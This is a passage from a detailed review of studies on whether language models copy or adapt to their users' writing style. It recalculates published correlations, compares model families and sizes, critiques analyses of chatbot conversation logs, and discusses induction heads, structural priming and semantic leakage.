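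A bigger problem is that the correlations don't match the scores. These are the tuned models' function-word scores in DailyDialog:

| Llama | Score | Gemma | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.540 | 1B | 0.570 |
| 3B | 0.546 | 4B | 0.518 |
| 8B | 0.553 | 12B | 0.518 |
| 70B | 0.528 | 27B | 0.493 |

The standard (Pearson) correlation multiplies each model's distance from the average size by its distance from the average score, adds up the products, and divides by a measure of the overall spread:

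r = −1.476 / √(3,879.5 × 0.004017) = −0.37

The published value is −0.233. The 70B model accounts for three quarters of the spread in size, so this kind of correlation depends heavily on a single model, which Blevins and colleagues also ran at reduced numerical precision. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, avoids giving it so much weight. Calculating both kinds from the published function-word scores gives:

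| Dialogues | Models | Published | Recalculated | By rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Base | −0.225 | −0.59 | −0.80 |
| Everyday | Tuned | −0.233 | −0.37 | −0.63 |
| Films | Base | −0.212 | +0.26 | +0.49 |
| Films | Tuned | −0.256 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Interviews | Base | −0.217 | +0.49 | +0.77 |
| Interviews | Tuned | −0.218 | +0.15 | +0.04 |

None of the published correlations with model size can be reproduced from the scores, and three of the six recalculated correlations are positive. Correlating size with the distance from the human score doesn't reproduce them either. The strongest published correlation, −0.563, is for base models repeating names in the interviews. Recalculated from the scores, it is +0.88, mostly because the 70B Llama model repeated more names than the others.

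With eight models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 in either direction to be significant. Among the base models, two correlations between size and function-word matching do so, but in opposite directions. Larger models matched function words less in everyday dialogues and more in interviews. The differences are tiny, with all eight scores within 0.014 of each other in the dialogues and within 0.017 in the interviews. These scores don't support a general rule that larger models match function words less.

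### The smallest models repeat more words

There is better support for an effect of size in the measure where Blevins and colleagues describe the trend as stable, the share of repeated words. These are the averages over both families, both types of training and all three collections:

| Sizes | Repeated words |
|---|---|
| 1B | 0.373 |
| 3B and 4B | 0.343 |
| 8B and 12B | 0.349 |
| 27B and 70B | 0.342 |

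The 1B models repeated more words than the next size up in all 12 comparisons. Beyond 3B or 4B, size made almost no difference. The comparisons involve only four pairs of models, so they are not independent, but the pattern is the same in both model families.

Grammar shows a similar pattern in the tuned models. In each family, the 1B model gained the most from having the real previous turn instead of an unrelated one. It also had the highest odds of reusing grammar rules once the amount of grammar was the same. A very small model may rely more on the text in front of it because it can produce less on its own, although neither study tested this. The difference is between the 1B models and all the others, so "larger models converge less" would be a misleading summary. The difference also concerns repeated words and grammar, which may not be style accommodation.

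### Different trends in Llama and Gemma

Pooling the Gemma and Llama families can also hide opposite trends. In DailyDialog, the tuned Gemma models' function-word scores fell from 0.570 at 1B to 0.493 at 27B, mostly between 1B and 4B. The tuned Llama models' scores rose slightly up to 8B and then fell. In the films, the largest tuned Llama model scored higher than the smallest (0.539 against 0.501), while Gemma's score fell from 0.557 to 0.465. Neither family's scores changed much with size in the interviews.

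On names, tuned Gemma models showed the opposite trend. Their scores rose with model size, from 0.053 to 0.067 in DailyDialog and from 0.067 to 0.102 in the films. Anyone who measured only names would conclude that larger Gemma models converge more.

The larger Gemma models may write longer replies, which could explain both trends. A longer reply has more room for a name from the previous turn, but it also contains more classes of function words that a short previous turn lacks. Consistent with this explanation, the score for matching the previous turn's length in DailyDialog fell from 0.733 to 0.610 as model size increased. The tuned replies also differed more from the base version's in their amount of grammar. The share within the central range common to both versions was 89 per cent at 1B and 33 per cent at 27B.

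The grammar results show the clearest split between the families. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* reports how much likelier each model was than the human to reuse a rule, before any adjustment for the amount of grammar. Converted to odds, where 1 means the same as the human, the results for the tuned models are:

| Llama | Odds compared with humans | Gemma | Odds compared with humans |
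|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.22 | 1B | 1.49 |
| 3B | 1.77 | 4B | 1.60 |
| 8B | 1.68 | 12B | 1.68 |
| 70B | 1.63 | 27B | 1.72 |

Reuse falls with each increase in model size for Llama but rises for Gemma. A study of only one family could easily have presented its trend as the effect of size. Models within a family can also differ in ways other than size. For instance, the two smaller Llama models belong to a later release (3.2) than the two larger ones (3.1).

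### Larger and newer models

Among the OLMo-2 base models, convergence to British spelling rose steadily with size, from 0.166 at 1B to 0.196 at 32B. The final versions showed no steady trend, but the 32B model converged most, at 0.096, compared with 0.053 to 0.068 for the three smaller models. For informal English, the final versions all had ratios below 0.02.

Some of the difference at 32B may come from training data, because the developers released separate sets of preference data for the 1B, 7B and 32B models. The final version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model that Kou and colleagues tested, had a ratio of 0.045 for British spelling, compared with 0.034 for the 7B version. The two were practically equal for informal English. Neither family's results support the claim that larger models converge less.

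*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found opposite effects of size within the same models, although it measured something more basic than style. The researchers tested seven base models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They put a short text before an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much this raised the model's score for a word in that text. A model turns such scores into probabilities to choose its next word.

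When the text was an unrelated word, such as "Calculator", the boost to that word grew from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest. When the text was a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the boost to "Munich" shrank from 9.69 to 2.30. The results follow a power law, with each doubling in size increasing the boost to unrelated words by about 16 per cent and reducing the boost to false answers by about 20 per cent. A second family of models showed the same two trends.

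Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at reproducing patterns from the text before them, but also better at rejecting content that conflicts with what they know. A user's spelling or slang can't be false, so models might treat it more like the random word, in which case larger base models would copy it more. The OLMo-2 base models' spelling fits that prediction, but the repeated words in the turn-replacement study don't, since the 1B models repeated the most. The experiment also measured scores for single words, and a boosted word may still be very unlikely to appear in a reply, as "calculator" probably is when the question is Germany's capital, even with a boost of 1.97.

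For the chatbots that most people use, comparisons by size are not possible, because their developers rarely publish the number of parameters. Kou and colleagues sent 100 of their requests, in each variety, to the five deployed chatbots in October 2026. These are the individual ratios:

| Chatbot | British spelling | Informal English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.187 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 | 0.022 |
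| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.089 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.190 | 0.037 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.191 | 0.012 |

Four of the five chatbots followed British spelling more than any of the tuned open models, whose highest ratio was 0.115. If these four are also larger than the open models, as they probably are, convergence on spelling doesn't keep falling as models grow. Their developers may also have trained them on more British text or rewarded them for keeping to the user's spelling. Whatever makes these chatbots follow British spelling does not also make them match a user's casual style.

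## What records of real chatbot conversations show

Experiments with rewritten requests show how a chatbot can respond to style. Researchers can use logs of ordinary conversations to measure how closely users' and chatbots' wording is correlated in practice, and whether the correlation changes during a conversation. Most of the published evidence from logs comes from WildChat and concerns ChatGPT.

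### ChatGPT in eight languages

Blevins calculated coordination scores for conversations of 2 to 10 exchanges with GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. In English, ChatGPT's average score for the nine classes of function words was 0.068, meaning it was 6.8 percentage points more likely than usual to use a word from a class when the user had just used one. Users scored 0.035. People talking to other people scored 0.036 in DailyDialog, and 0.022 and 0.020 on the two sides of the Ubuntu technical-support chats. Blevins concludes that people adapt to ChatGPT about as much as to each other, but that ChatGPT over-converges.

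The difference was larger for a list of 100 common nouns, such as "code", "story" and "customer". ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141, compared with 0.103 to 0.132 in the human conversations. ChatGPT also outscored its users in the other seven languages:

| Language | Function words: ChatGPT | Function words: users | Nouns: ChatGPT | Nouns: users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.442 | 0.141 |
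| French | 0.084 | 0.032 | 0.514 | 0.119 |
| Spanish | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.471 | 0.113 |
| Portuguese | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.437 | 0.107 |
| Italian | 0.135 | 0.052 | 0.414 | 0.119 |
| Russian | 0.093 | 0.034 | 0.542 | 0.135 |
| Turkish | 0.084 | 0.030 | 0.360 | 0.107 |
| Chinese | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.590 | 0.144 |

The languages can't be ranked from these scores because the dictionaries cover different word classes. The Italian average covers only five classes, and quantifiers, which score 0.337, account for half of it. The Turkish list of nouns includes "the" and "and", probably because some users mixed English into their messages.

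The English average depends heavily on negation, for which ChatGPT scored 0.213. Its next highest score was 0.086, for personal pronouns. Without negation, ChatGPT's average falls to 0.050, compared with 0.041 for the speakers in DailyDialog and about 0.02 in the Ubuntu chats. The DailyDialog speakers scored higher than ChatGPT on articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers. Blevins writes that models "dramatically overfit to their users' style", but the evidence for this is weak for function words other than negations.

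### How much length and topic could explain

Blevins doesn't control for message length or topic. The sample balances the number of exchanges per conversation, but not how much people write in each. English WildChat messages average about 213 tokens, compared with 14 in DailyDialog and 20 in the Ubuntu chats.

Length matching alone can raise a coordination score. When Gao and colleagues controlled for reply length in US Supreme Court hearings, lawyers' apparent coordination with judges fell to between a fifth and a seventh of its original size for articles, auxiliary verbs and impersonal pronouns. The difference in coordination between lawyers and judges also shrank greatly. Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis on chatbot logs, where lengths vary at least as much.

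Length could also explain why ChatGPT scores higher than its users. Suppose that a noun appears in 5 per cent of users' messages and in 16 per cent of ChatGPT's longer replies. Suppose also that 3 per cent of neighbouring pairs of messages both contain it, whoever wrote first. The scores are then

ChatGPT: 0.03 / 0.05 − 0.16 = 0.44

users: 0.03 / 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.14

These invented rates give almost exactly the published noun scores, even though the overlap is the same in both directions. ChatGPT scores three times as high only because the noun is about three times as common in its replies.

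Blevins doesn't publish the real rates, so this calculation shows only that the difference could arise even if both sides adapted equally. Two results fit this explanation. In the Ubuntu chats, where both sides write short messages, the two sides' noun scores were almost equal, at 0.104 and 0.103. In WildChat, ChatGPT's lead over its users was smallest for prepositions, which even short messages often contain, and largest for negations, which short messages often lack.

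Topic is a more obvious problem for the noun scores. If a user asks how to open a file, an answer that avoided the word "file" would be strange. Blevins tried to keep only nouns that have a synonym, so that each would reflect a choice of words, but a dictionary synonym doesn't always fit the conversation. Much of the 0.442 probably comes from answering the question. The function-word scores are better evidence of style accommodation, but without a control for length they don't show how strong it is.

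### GPT-4o's first reply and what followed

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's replies were 0.068 more similar to the messages of the user it was talking to than to a stranger's. The corresponding gap for users' messages was 0.037.

GPT-4o's figure of 0.068 matches Blevins's only by coincidence, because the units are different. Blevins's is a difference between two probabilities, while GPT-4o's is a difference between two cosine similarities, for example 0.56 with the model's own user and 0.492 with a stranger. A model that used articles in every reply would have a coordination score of zero for articles, but it could still vary the proportion of articles in its replies to suit each user, which would widen the gap in cosine similarity. In both studies the model's figure is about twice the users', but the matching figures don't show that the effects are the same size.

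GPT-4o's first reply had a gap of 0.171, two and a half times the average for its later replies. The gap dropped after the first reply and stayed level over the next ten.

The comparison may exaggerate how closely the first reply matches the user's style. Chen and colleagues drew the random user message from any point in another conversation. An opening message usually contains a whole request, while many later ones are short instructions like "continue" or "make it shorter". A longer message has a fuller profile of function words, so it tends to resemble any reply more. Part of the 0.171 may therefore reflect the difference between opening messages and later ones. Comparing each first reply with the opening messages of other conversations would remove this problem.

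Topic also contributes to the gaps, as Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the users' side suggests. They sorted the conversations by keywords in the first message:

| Topic | Conversations | Users' gap | Change in gap per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 465 | 0.055 | −0.001 |
| Creative writing | 152 | 0.061 | +0.004 |
| Factual questions | 54 | 0.055 | −0.001 |
| Advice | 22 | 0.007 | −0.002 |
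| No keyword | 626 | 0.018 | +0.008 |

The sorting is rough enough that "What is the function of the liver?" would count as coding, because "function" is a coding keyword and coding takes priority. Even so, the gap in conversations without a keyword is only half the overall average of 0.037, and topic may contribute to that gap too. There is no such breakdown for GPT-4o's replies, but their gap was largest for prepositions and articles, which Chen and colleagues regard as dependent on topic.

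Only the conversations without a keyword showed a reliable change over time. Chen and colleagues suggest that users adapt more when the task leaves them free to choose their wording. That is possible, but they don't report testing whether the topics differ. With 152 creative-writing conversations, a true change of 0.008 per turn would be hard to distinguish from no change.

### How far users drifted

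Across all topics, the users' gap grew by 0.004 per turn, and the growth came from two kinds of pronoun, "you" and "I". Users' rates of "you" and related words moved closer to their own model's by 0.00079 per turn, relative to a random partner. Over nine turns this adds up to 0.7 percentage points, or about one word in every eight 18-word messages. The change for "I" was slightly smaller.

This drift is an average. Similarity to the model rose in 50.2 per cent of conversations and fell in nearly all the others. The result also depends on the first of the ten turns. When Chen and colleagues left it out, the growth halved to 0.002 and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to having less data, but that would not by itself halve the estimate.

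The falling use of "I" may have little to do with the chatbot, since it fell faster in the Switchboard telephone calls. Chen and colleagues think that people generally refer to themselves less as a conversation develops. If so, users' writing would become more like that of GPT-4o, which rarely writes "I", without users adapting to it.

For Switchboard speakers, the gap was negative, at −0.031 for function words and −0.014 for sentence structure. The two collections differ in more than whether the partner was a chatbot, so these results alone don't show that people converge with chatbots and diverge from each other. Switchboard is speech and averages 18 tokens per turn, while the GPT-4o conversations are written and average more than 300. The same chatbot took part in every WildChat conversation, while the partners in the telephone calls varied.

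Chen and colleagues therefore compare only the direction of the effects, but even that may depend on the setting. Blevins found weak convergence in the Ubuntu chats, which are also between people but are written. Running both measures on the same written human conversations would show whether the medium or the measure explains the difference.

### Conversations from other countries

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a study presented at a conference in August 2026, analysed 148,484 human-AI conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. The two sides converged in meaning in about 77 per cent of conversations but diverged in language in about 57 per cent. The study describes how they adapted to each other as asymmetric and led by the AI.

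The conference abstract doesn't define convergence or give the percentages expected by chance. If convergence means a gap narrowed, the language result could easily be due to chance, since random variation would narrow the gap in roughly half of the conversations. The 77 per cent is more striking, but it could arise because a chatbot is supposed to answer the question and people often get more specific about what they want as they go on.

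Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, in *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*, found a similar split in single answers. Models' answers were closer to the question in meaning than human answers were, but less close in style. This fits poorly with Blevins's claim that models over-converge on style, although a model could use negations when its user does and still sound much less like the user than another person would.

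*Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* (Chang and Wang, 2025) compared users from different cultures. The data came from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Chang and Wang say they analysed 1,500 conversations, but PRISM contains 8,011, so they may have meant participants. They calculated language style matching (LSM) for 112 LIWC categories, which include emotions and social behaviour as well as function words.

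They then tested whether one side's earlier use of a category helped predict the other side's later use. Depending on the cultural group, users' language predicted the models' in 47 to 81 per cent of categories, and the models' language predicted the users' in 18 to 46 per cent. Chang and Wang conclude that models adapt to users more than users adapt to models. But users also choose the subject. If someone brings up a family quarrel, the model's next reply will contain more words about family and emotion whether or not it copies the user's style.

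The differences between cultures are harder to interpret. For example, countries can be ranked on indulgence, a measure of how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves. Models appeared to adapt to users from high-ranking countries in 81 per cent of categories, and to users from low-ranking countries in 52 per cent. These figures are the share of categories with a statistically significant result, and a larger group produces more significant results even if the effect is equally strong. A fair comparison would need equal amounts of data from each group.

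Chang and Wang also found more matching on words such as "need" and "must" with users from countries that accept strong hierarchies. The difference was 0.16 on the LSM scale (p = 0.0003). This passes their correction for testing 112 categories, which requires a p value below about 0.00045. But they also tested six cultural dimensions, and the result would not pass a correction for all 672 combinations, which requires a p value below about 0.00007. Words like "need" and "must" are also often absent from both messages, which LSM counts as a perfect match.

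### Why the studies disagree about change over time

The studies that looked for change during a conversation used different definitions of it:

| Study | What was measured at each turn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Similarity to the partner minus similarity to a stranger | Slow growth for users, none for the model after its first reply |
| Blevins | Coordination with the preceding turn | No trend for function words in English, mixed trends in other languages |
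| Mitiaeva and Xiao | Similarity to the preceding turn | Early fall, then slow decline |
| Chang and Wang | LSM in each category | Change above the average in 58 categories and below it in 40 |

Chang and Wang's result doesn't show that convergence grows, although they interpret it as support for that. They counted a category as converging if its change per turn was significantly higher than the average across categories. Some categories will always be above average, even if matching falls in all of them. If matching fell by 0.02 per turn on average, a category where it fell by only 0.01 could count as converging.

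*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) analysed 15,881 WildChat conversations. It averaged four kinds of similarity between neighbouring messages: shared words, function words, markers of rapport such as thanks and apologies, and sentiment. The average fell steeply in the first 10 to 20 per cent of a conversation, then more slowly. ChatGPT's match with users' sentiment fell most clearly, declining in 57 per cent of conversations and rising in 43 per cent. Its match in function words hardly changed overall, falling in 52 per cent and rising in 48 per cent.

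Mitiaeva and Xiao didn't subtract similarity to strangers, so the decline they found in similarity could come from any change in what people write as a conversation goes on, such as shorter requests. Similarity also fell early in their human conversations before levelling off, so the early fall isn't specific to chatbots. Greetings may explain some of the fall in human conversations, since "Hi, how are you?" and "Hi, I'm good, how are you?" are unusually alike.

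The remaining two studies largely agree about the model. If it picks up a user's style in the first reply and then keeps it, later replies will match that user equally well, and a test for a trend across those replies will find none. Including the first reply can produce an apparent decline in the gap, such as the −0.005 per turn that Chen and colleagues reported. If the gap is 0.171 in the first reply and 0.068 in each of the next ten, a straight line fitted to these eleven values has a slope of −0.0047, so one reply can account for nearly all of the decline.

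In Blevins's English conversations, ChatGPT's function-word score changed by only −0.0006 per turn, which could easily be chance. There is no sign of an unusually high first score followed by a drop. The difference from GPT-4o may be due to the different models or measures, or comparing opening messages with later ones may have inflated GPT-4o's first gap. The lack of a later trend doesn't mean that the model never adapted, but it doesn't prove early adaptation either, because an unchanging topic would also produce a constant gap.

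The studies disagree more about users, but Blevins's measure could hardly have detected the drift in pronouns. It groups "I" and "you" in one class and records only whether a message contains any word from that class, so the score might not change if a user wrote "you" more often and "I" less often. The conversations also differed in length. Blevins used conversations of up to 10 exchanges, while 1,313 of the 1,319 GPT-4o conversations had at least nine user turns in the analysis.

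The other languages in Blevins's data don't show a common pattern. Of 32 tests covering function words and nouns for both speakers, 10 found a significant trend, when chance alone would produce one or two. Some of the trends are probably real, but four were upward and six downward. In Russian, both ChatGPT and its users coordinated more on function words as conversations went on, and in Portuguese both coordinated less. Wang and colleagues found no more convergence in sentence complexity in chatbot logs than chance would produce.

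### Old models and newer logs

All these results come from old models. The original WildChat covers 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), and Blevins's results come from the GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 of that period. Chen and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o from May to November 2024. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

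Comparing older and newer models within WildChat is only a weak guide to what has changed since, because different people used the models at different times and for different purposes. Mitiaeva and Xiao found the highest similarity for GPT-3.5 and the steepest declines for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Their newest model, GPT-4.1 Mini, accounted for 8.5 per cent of conversations. In a smaller check on 499 GPT-3.5 conversations, Chen and colleagues found a users' gap of 0.034, almost the same as for GPT-4o. They didn't report the model's gap for GPT-3.5.

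*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses a newer, larger public release of WildChat that runs to 31 July 2025. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations from links that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public. The conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT accounts for 72 per cent of them, and only 946 are with Claude.

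Yan and colleagues compared the toxicity of users' messages with that of chatbots' replies, but didn't measure function words or formality. On every platform, conversations in which the user's messages were more toxic also tended to have more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 on one of their two toxicity detectors. They conclude that toxic users elicit toxic replies. Some of the correlation may come from the requests themselves, since a reply that translates an insult will also contain an insult.

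Logs collected from public links could also overstate everyday accommodation, because people may be more likely to share a conversation in which the chatbot imitates them amusingly. WildChat has a different bias, because its users knew that researchers would see what they wrote. Nobody seems to have published a study of style accommodation in ShareChat. The dataset records the model version for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, so researchers could measure each version separately and compare its replies only with messages on the same topic and of similar length.

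## Copying from the context or adapting to a person

There are two main explanations for why a chat model copies its user's style, and scores for how closely it does so don't show which is right. The first is that training on documents makes the model keep to the style of whatever text is in its context, no matter who wrote it. The second is that the model adapts to the person it is talking to, either because it learned to do so from human dialogues in its training data or because developers rewarded replies that please users.

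In an ordinary chat, both explanations predict that a casual message will get a more casual reply. They differ in these situations:

| What a researcher changes | Copying from the context | Adapting to a person |
|---|---|---|
| The same text comes from the user or from a quoted document | Equal shift toward it | Larger shift when the user wrote it |
| The partner's stated status | No effect | Larger shift toward high status, if the model learned human habits |
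| The message addresses the model or somebody else | No effect | Larger shift when it addresses the model |
| The model's copying circuits are off | The shift disappears | Some of the shift may remain |

### How a model comes to repeat its context

Next-token prediction rewards a model for continuing a document in the same style. A document that begins "hey so i", for example, will probably have few capital letters later on. Blevins and colleagues think this is why models converged in their turn-replacement study, since many training documents have a single author.

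Researchers have identified some of the circuits that do the copying. A model's attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads, called induction heads, continue patterns that have occurred before. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If the text contains "waxwing" and a later word starts with the token "w", an induction head makes "ax" more likely to come next.

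Feucht and colleagues also found heads that copy the meaning of whole words and help with translation. When they switched off 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and prompted it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Copying exact wording and copying meaning therefore depend partly on different heads.

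A word can also become more likely without any repeated pattern. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked models for a country's capital after a sentence that named another country's capital. In Llama-3.1-8B, that sentence moved the other capital from an average rank of about 1,757th among possible next tokens to about 38th. With 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads switched off, the other capital ranked about 1,290th even after the same sentence. The correct answer ranked first every time.

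The published scores allow a rough estimate of what such a boost could do to style. Before the sentence, the correct city was typically about 47,000 times as likely as the wrong one, and afterwards about 2,200 times. The wrong city became roughly 20 times as likely relative to the right one, but still had almost no chance of appearing. If the same boost applied to two equally likely words, such as "jumper" and "sweater", the one already in the text would then have a probability of about 95 per cent. Niu and colleagues tested only factual questions, so the boost may be quite different for choices of style.

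These circuits explain a repeated name or phrase better than they explain a generally casual tone. Training on consistent documents is a more plausible cause of the tone, since a model can write casually without reusing any of the user's words.

### Why a similarity score can't decide

In most chats, the user's message is both the text in view and the partner's way of writing, so a score can't separate the two. A pasted letter could. Suppose that a user asks for advice about a letter, and that the user's own words and the letter can each be casual (20 on a formality scale from 0 to 100) or formal (80). Two invented models respond as follows:

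copying model: reply = 50 + 0.1 × user + 0.1 × letter

adapting model: reply = 50 + 0.2 × user

| User's own words | Letter | Copying model's reply | Adapting model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Casual | 54 | 54 |
| Casual | Formal | 60 | 54 |
| Formal | Casual | 60 | 66 |
| Formal | Formal | 66 | 66 |

The two models' replies differ in formality only in the middle rows. In the first and last rows, they are equally formal, so a study that used only such conversations would find the same similarity scores and response slope (0.2) for both models.

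A model could do both, shifting strongly toward the user's style and weakly toward the letter's. Researchers would also have to vary the order and length of the two texts, because recent or longer passages may influence a model more. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on style.

### What the first reply resembles

Blevins and colleagues partly separated the partner from the rest of the text. The model replaced one of the two speakers from the sixth turn on. On most measures, its first reply was closer to that speaker's earlier turns (the second and fourth) than to the partner's (the first, third and fifth). The human replies showed the same pattern, because people write more like themselves than like their partners.

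This rules out the simplest kind of copying, in which a model imitates the nearest text, because the nearest text was the partner's fifth turn. But it doesn't support adaptation to a partner, since a model that continues a film script should make each character sound like that character's earlier lines. The content of the turns may also contribute. In a radio interview, one speaker mostly asks and the other mostly answers, so a sensible answer will resemble earlier answers even if the model doesn't track anyone's style.

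Repeated names followed a different pattern, with the models' overlap rising sharply at the fifth turn, much more than people's did. Blevins and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward recent text. They also saw small rises at the first turn for several measures. The partner wrote the first, third and fifth turns, so copying from particular positions in the text would explain why the third had less influence, but adaptation to the partner's general style would not. However, the bias toward recent text is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because priming in people also fades with distance.

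In a real chat, the context includes the model's own earlier turns from its second reply onward. If models continue the style of their own role, each reply should help set the style of the next. This could be one reason why GPT-4o's similarity to its users dropped after the first reply and then stayed level, although the drop may also be due to differences between opening messages and later ones.

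The GPT-4o personas that Kandra and colleagues studied became more alike even when the measure counted only the partner's earlier grammar. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o conditions its language on the whole conversation and can retain far more of the exact wording than a person can. They also say that a language model keeps no explicit mental model of how its partner writes, but their experiment didn't test this.

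### Priming without a partner

If copying from the context is enough, models should repeat sentence structures even when there is no conversation. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, tested this with pairs of unrelated sentences. The first was, for example, "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" or "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". The second was "The professor sent the tea to the band", which shares its structure with the first version. They measured

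priming effect = log P(second sentence | first has the same structure) − log P(second sentence | first has the other structure)

A positive value means that a matching first sentence makes the second more likely. In GPT-2 Large, a base model from 2019, this happened in 60.5 per cent of pairs for active sentences, 65.4 per cent for "sent the tea to the band", 72.1 per cent for "sent the band the tea" and 81.0 per cent for passives. Chance would give 50 per cent. The pairs shared no nouns or verbs, so repeated content words can't explain the result.

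The effect was stronger when the first sentence came immediately before the second, and it grew as the researchers added more sentences with the same structure, up to five. Repeating words also strengthened it. For two of the four structures, repeating only the function words gave the largest boost, whereas structural priming in people doesn't depend on repeated function words. A chat model's copying of a partner's function words and grammar may therefore be partly the same effect.

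Sinclair and colleagues also tested DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on dialogues. None of the three DialoGPT models showed priming for all four structures. Only GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL did. If models learned from human conversation to repeat structures, the extra training should have increased priming. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to DialoGPT because the test used isolated sentences rather than dialogues.

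Later work found more features of human priming in language models. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reported that priming is stronger when sentences share words and when the structure is rarer. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* found a similar pattern in dialogue, where having the real previous turn mattered more for rare grammatical rules than for common ones. A model's fixed habits don't easily explain that pattern, although a shared topic could contribute to it.

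These priming tests mostly measured how probable a given sentence was, whereas a chatbot has to write its own. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had seven base models complete sentences such as "The student sent the". When the preceding sentence had a structure like "gave a toy to a man", the models used that structure more often than when the preceding sentence had a different structure or there was none. The effect was stronger when the new sentence continued with the same person, as in "The man sent the". Completions with the matching structure also repeated more words from the preceding sentence.

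A program sorted the completions by structure and agreed with human annotators on 86 to 90 per cent of those they checked. It was much less reliable for the structure with "to" or "for". In one model's completions, only half of those it labelled this way were correct, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the models had no instruction tuning and no partner, so this kind of repetition requires neither.

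### Leakage from irrelevant text

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) describe a related effect that they call semantic leakage, in which irrelevant information in a prompt influences what a model writes. They found it in 13 models. In an example that Augustin and colleagues retell, GPT-4o continued the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver".

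To measure leakage, researchers compare this continuation with one from a control prompt that doesn't mention yellow. If the first is closer in meaning to "yellow" in more than half of the pairs, the model leaks. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) found rates above 50 per cent for every model it tested. The paired design makes this better evidence than a similarity score, because a model that wrote about school buses whatever the prompt would not score above chance.

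It is hard to see leakage as an attempt to suit the user, since nobody asked for a job that matches the man's favourite colour. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) makes that reading even less plausible. It gave models a secret, told them to hide it, and had them write stories about something else. Another model then tried to detect the secret from the stories. Any influence the secret had on a story was one the model had been told to avoid.

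Topic leakage differs from style copying. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) comes closer to measuring style copying because it studied irrelevant emotional expression. The instruction-tuned version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model leaked 8 per cent less than the base version. If this leakage came from tuning that rewards pleasing replies, the tuned version should have leaked more. The researchers suggest that tuned models are better at ignoring expression irrelevant to the task.

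Priming and leakage show that a model can follow its context when there is no one to adapt to, but they can't show whether a partner has any further effect. A test of that has to change something about the partner.

### Changing who the partner is

The obvious comparison for a test of status is how people adapt to each other. *Echoes of power* (2011) presents the prediction that speakers adapt more to powerful people than to others, and that powerful people adapt less. It also mentions the opposite theory, that high-status speakers adapt more because they want others to understand them.

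Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested the first prediction on six instruction-tuned models. Two copies of a model played roles such as a school principal and a teacher. The researchers first measured how principals talk to principals and teachers to teachers, using eight classes of function words. In the mixed conversations, a speaker got one point for each class in which their rate was closer to the partner's usual rate than to their own, so the maximum was 8:

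| Model | Low-status speaker | High-status speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The low-status speaker scored slightly higher in every model, as the theory predicts, but Vijjini and colleagues report that the differences were not statistically significant.

The high scores are also difficult to interpret. If the teacher scored 7.1 and the principal 6.7, both must have moved more than halfway toward the other's usual rate in at least 5.8 of the 8 classes (7.1 + 6.7 − 8). They would have swapped styles, whereas convergence normally brings two speakers together somewhere in between. The GPT scores have a simpler explanation, because a model that wrote both roles in much the same style would score about 4 by chance.

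GPT-5's response to instructions raises further doubt. The two speakers scored 4.4 and 3.8 when the researchers told GPT-5 to adapt strongly, and 4.8 and 4.9 when they told it not to adapt at all. Either GPT-5 can't control this behaviour, or the measure doesn't capture it.

Vijjini and colleagues also compared two models before and after preference training. They found little change in adaptation and concluded that models learn it before this stage. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that preference training usually reduces convergence, and it counts against the idea that ordinary tuning for pleasing replies is the main cause. Preference training can still produce convergence if developers specifically reward it, as Kou and colleagues showed with dialect.

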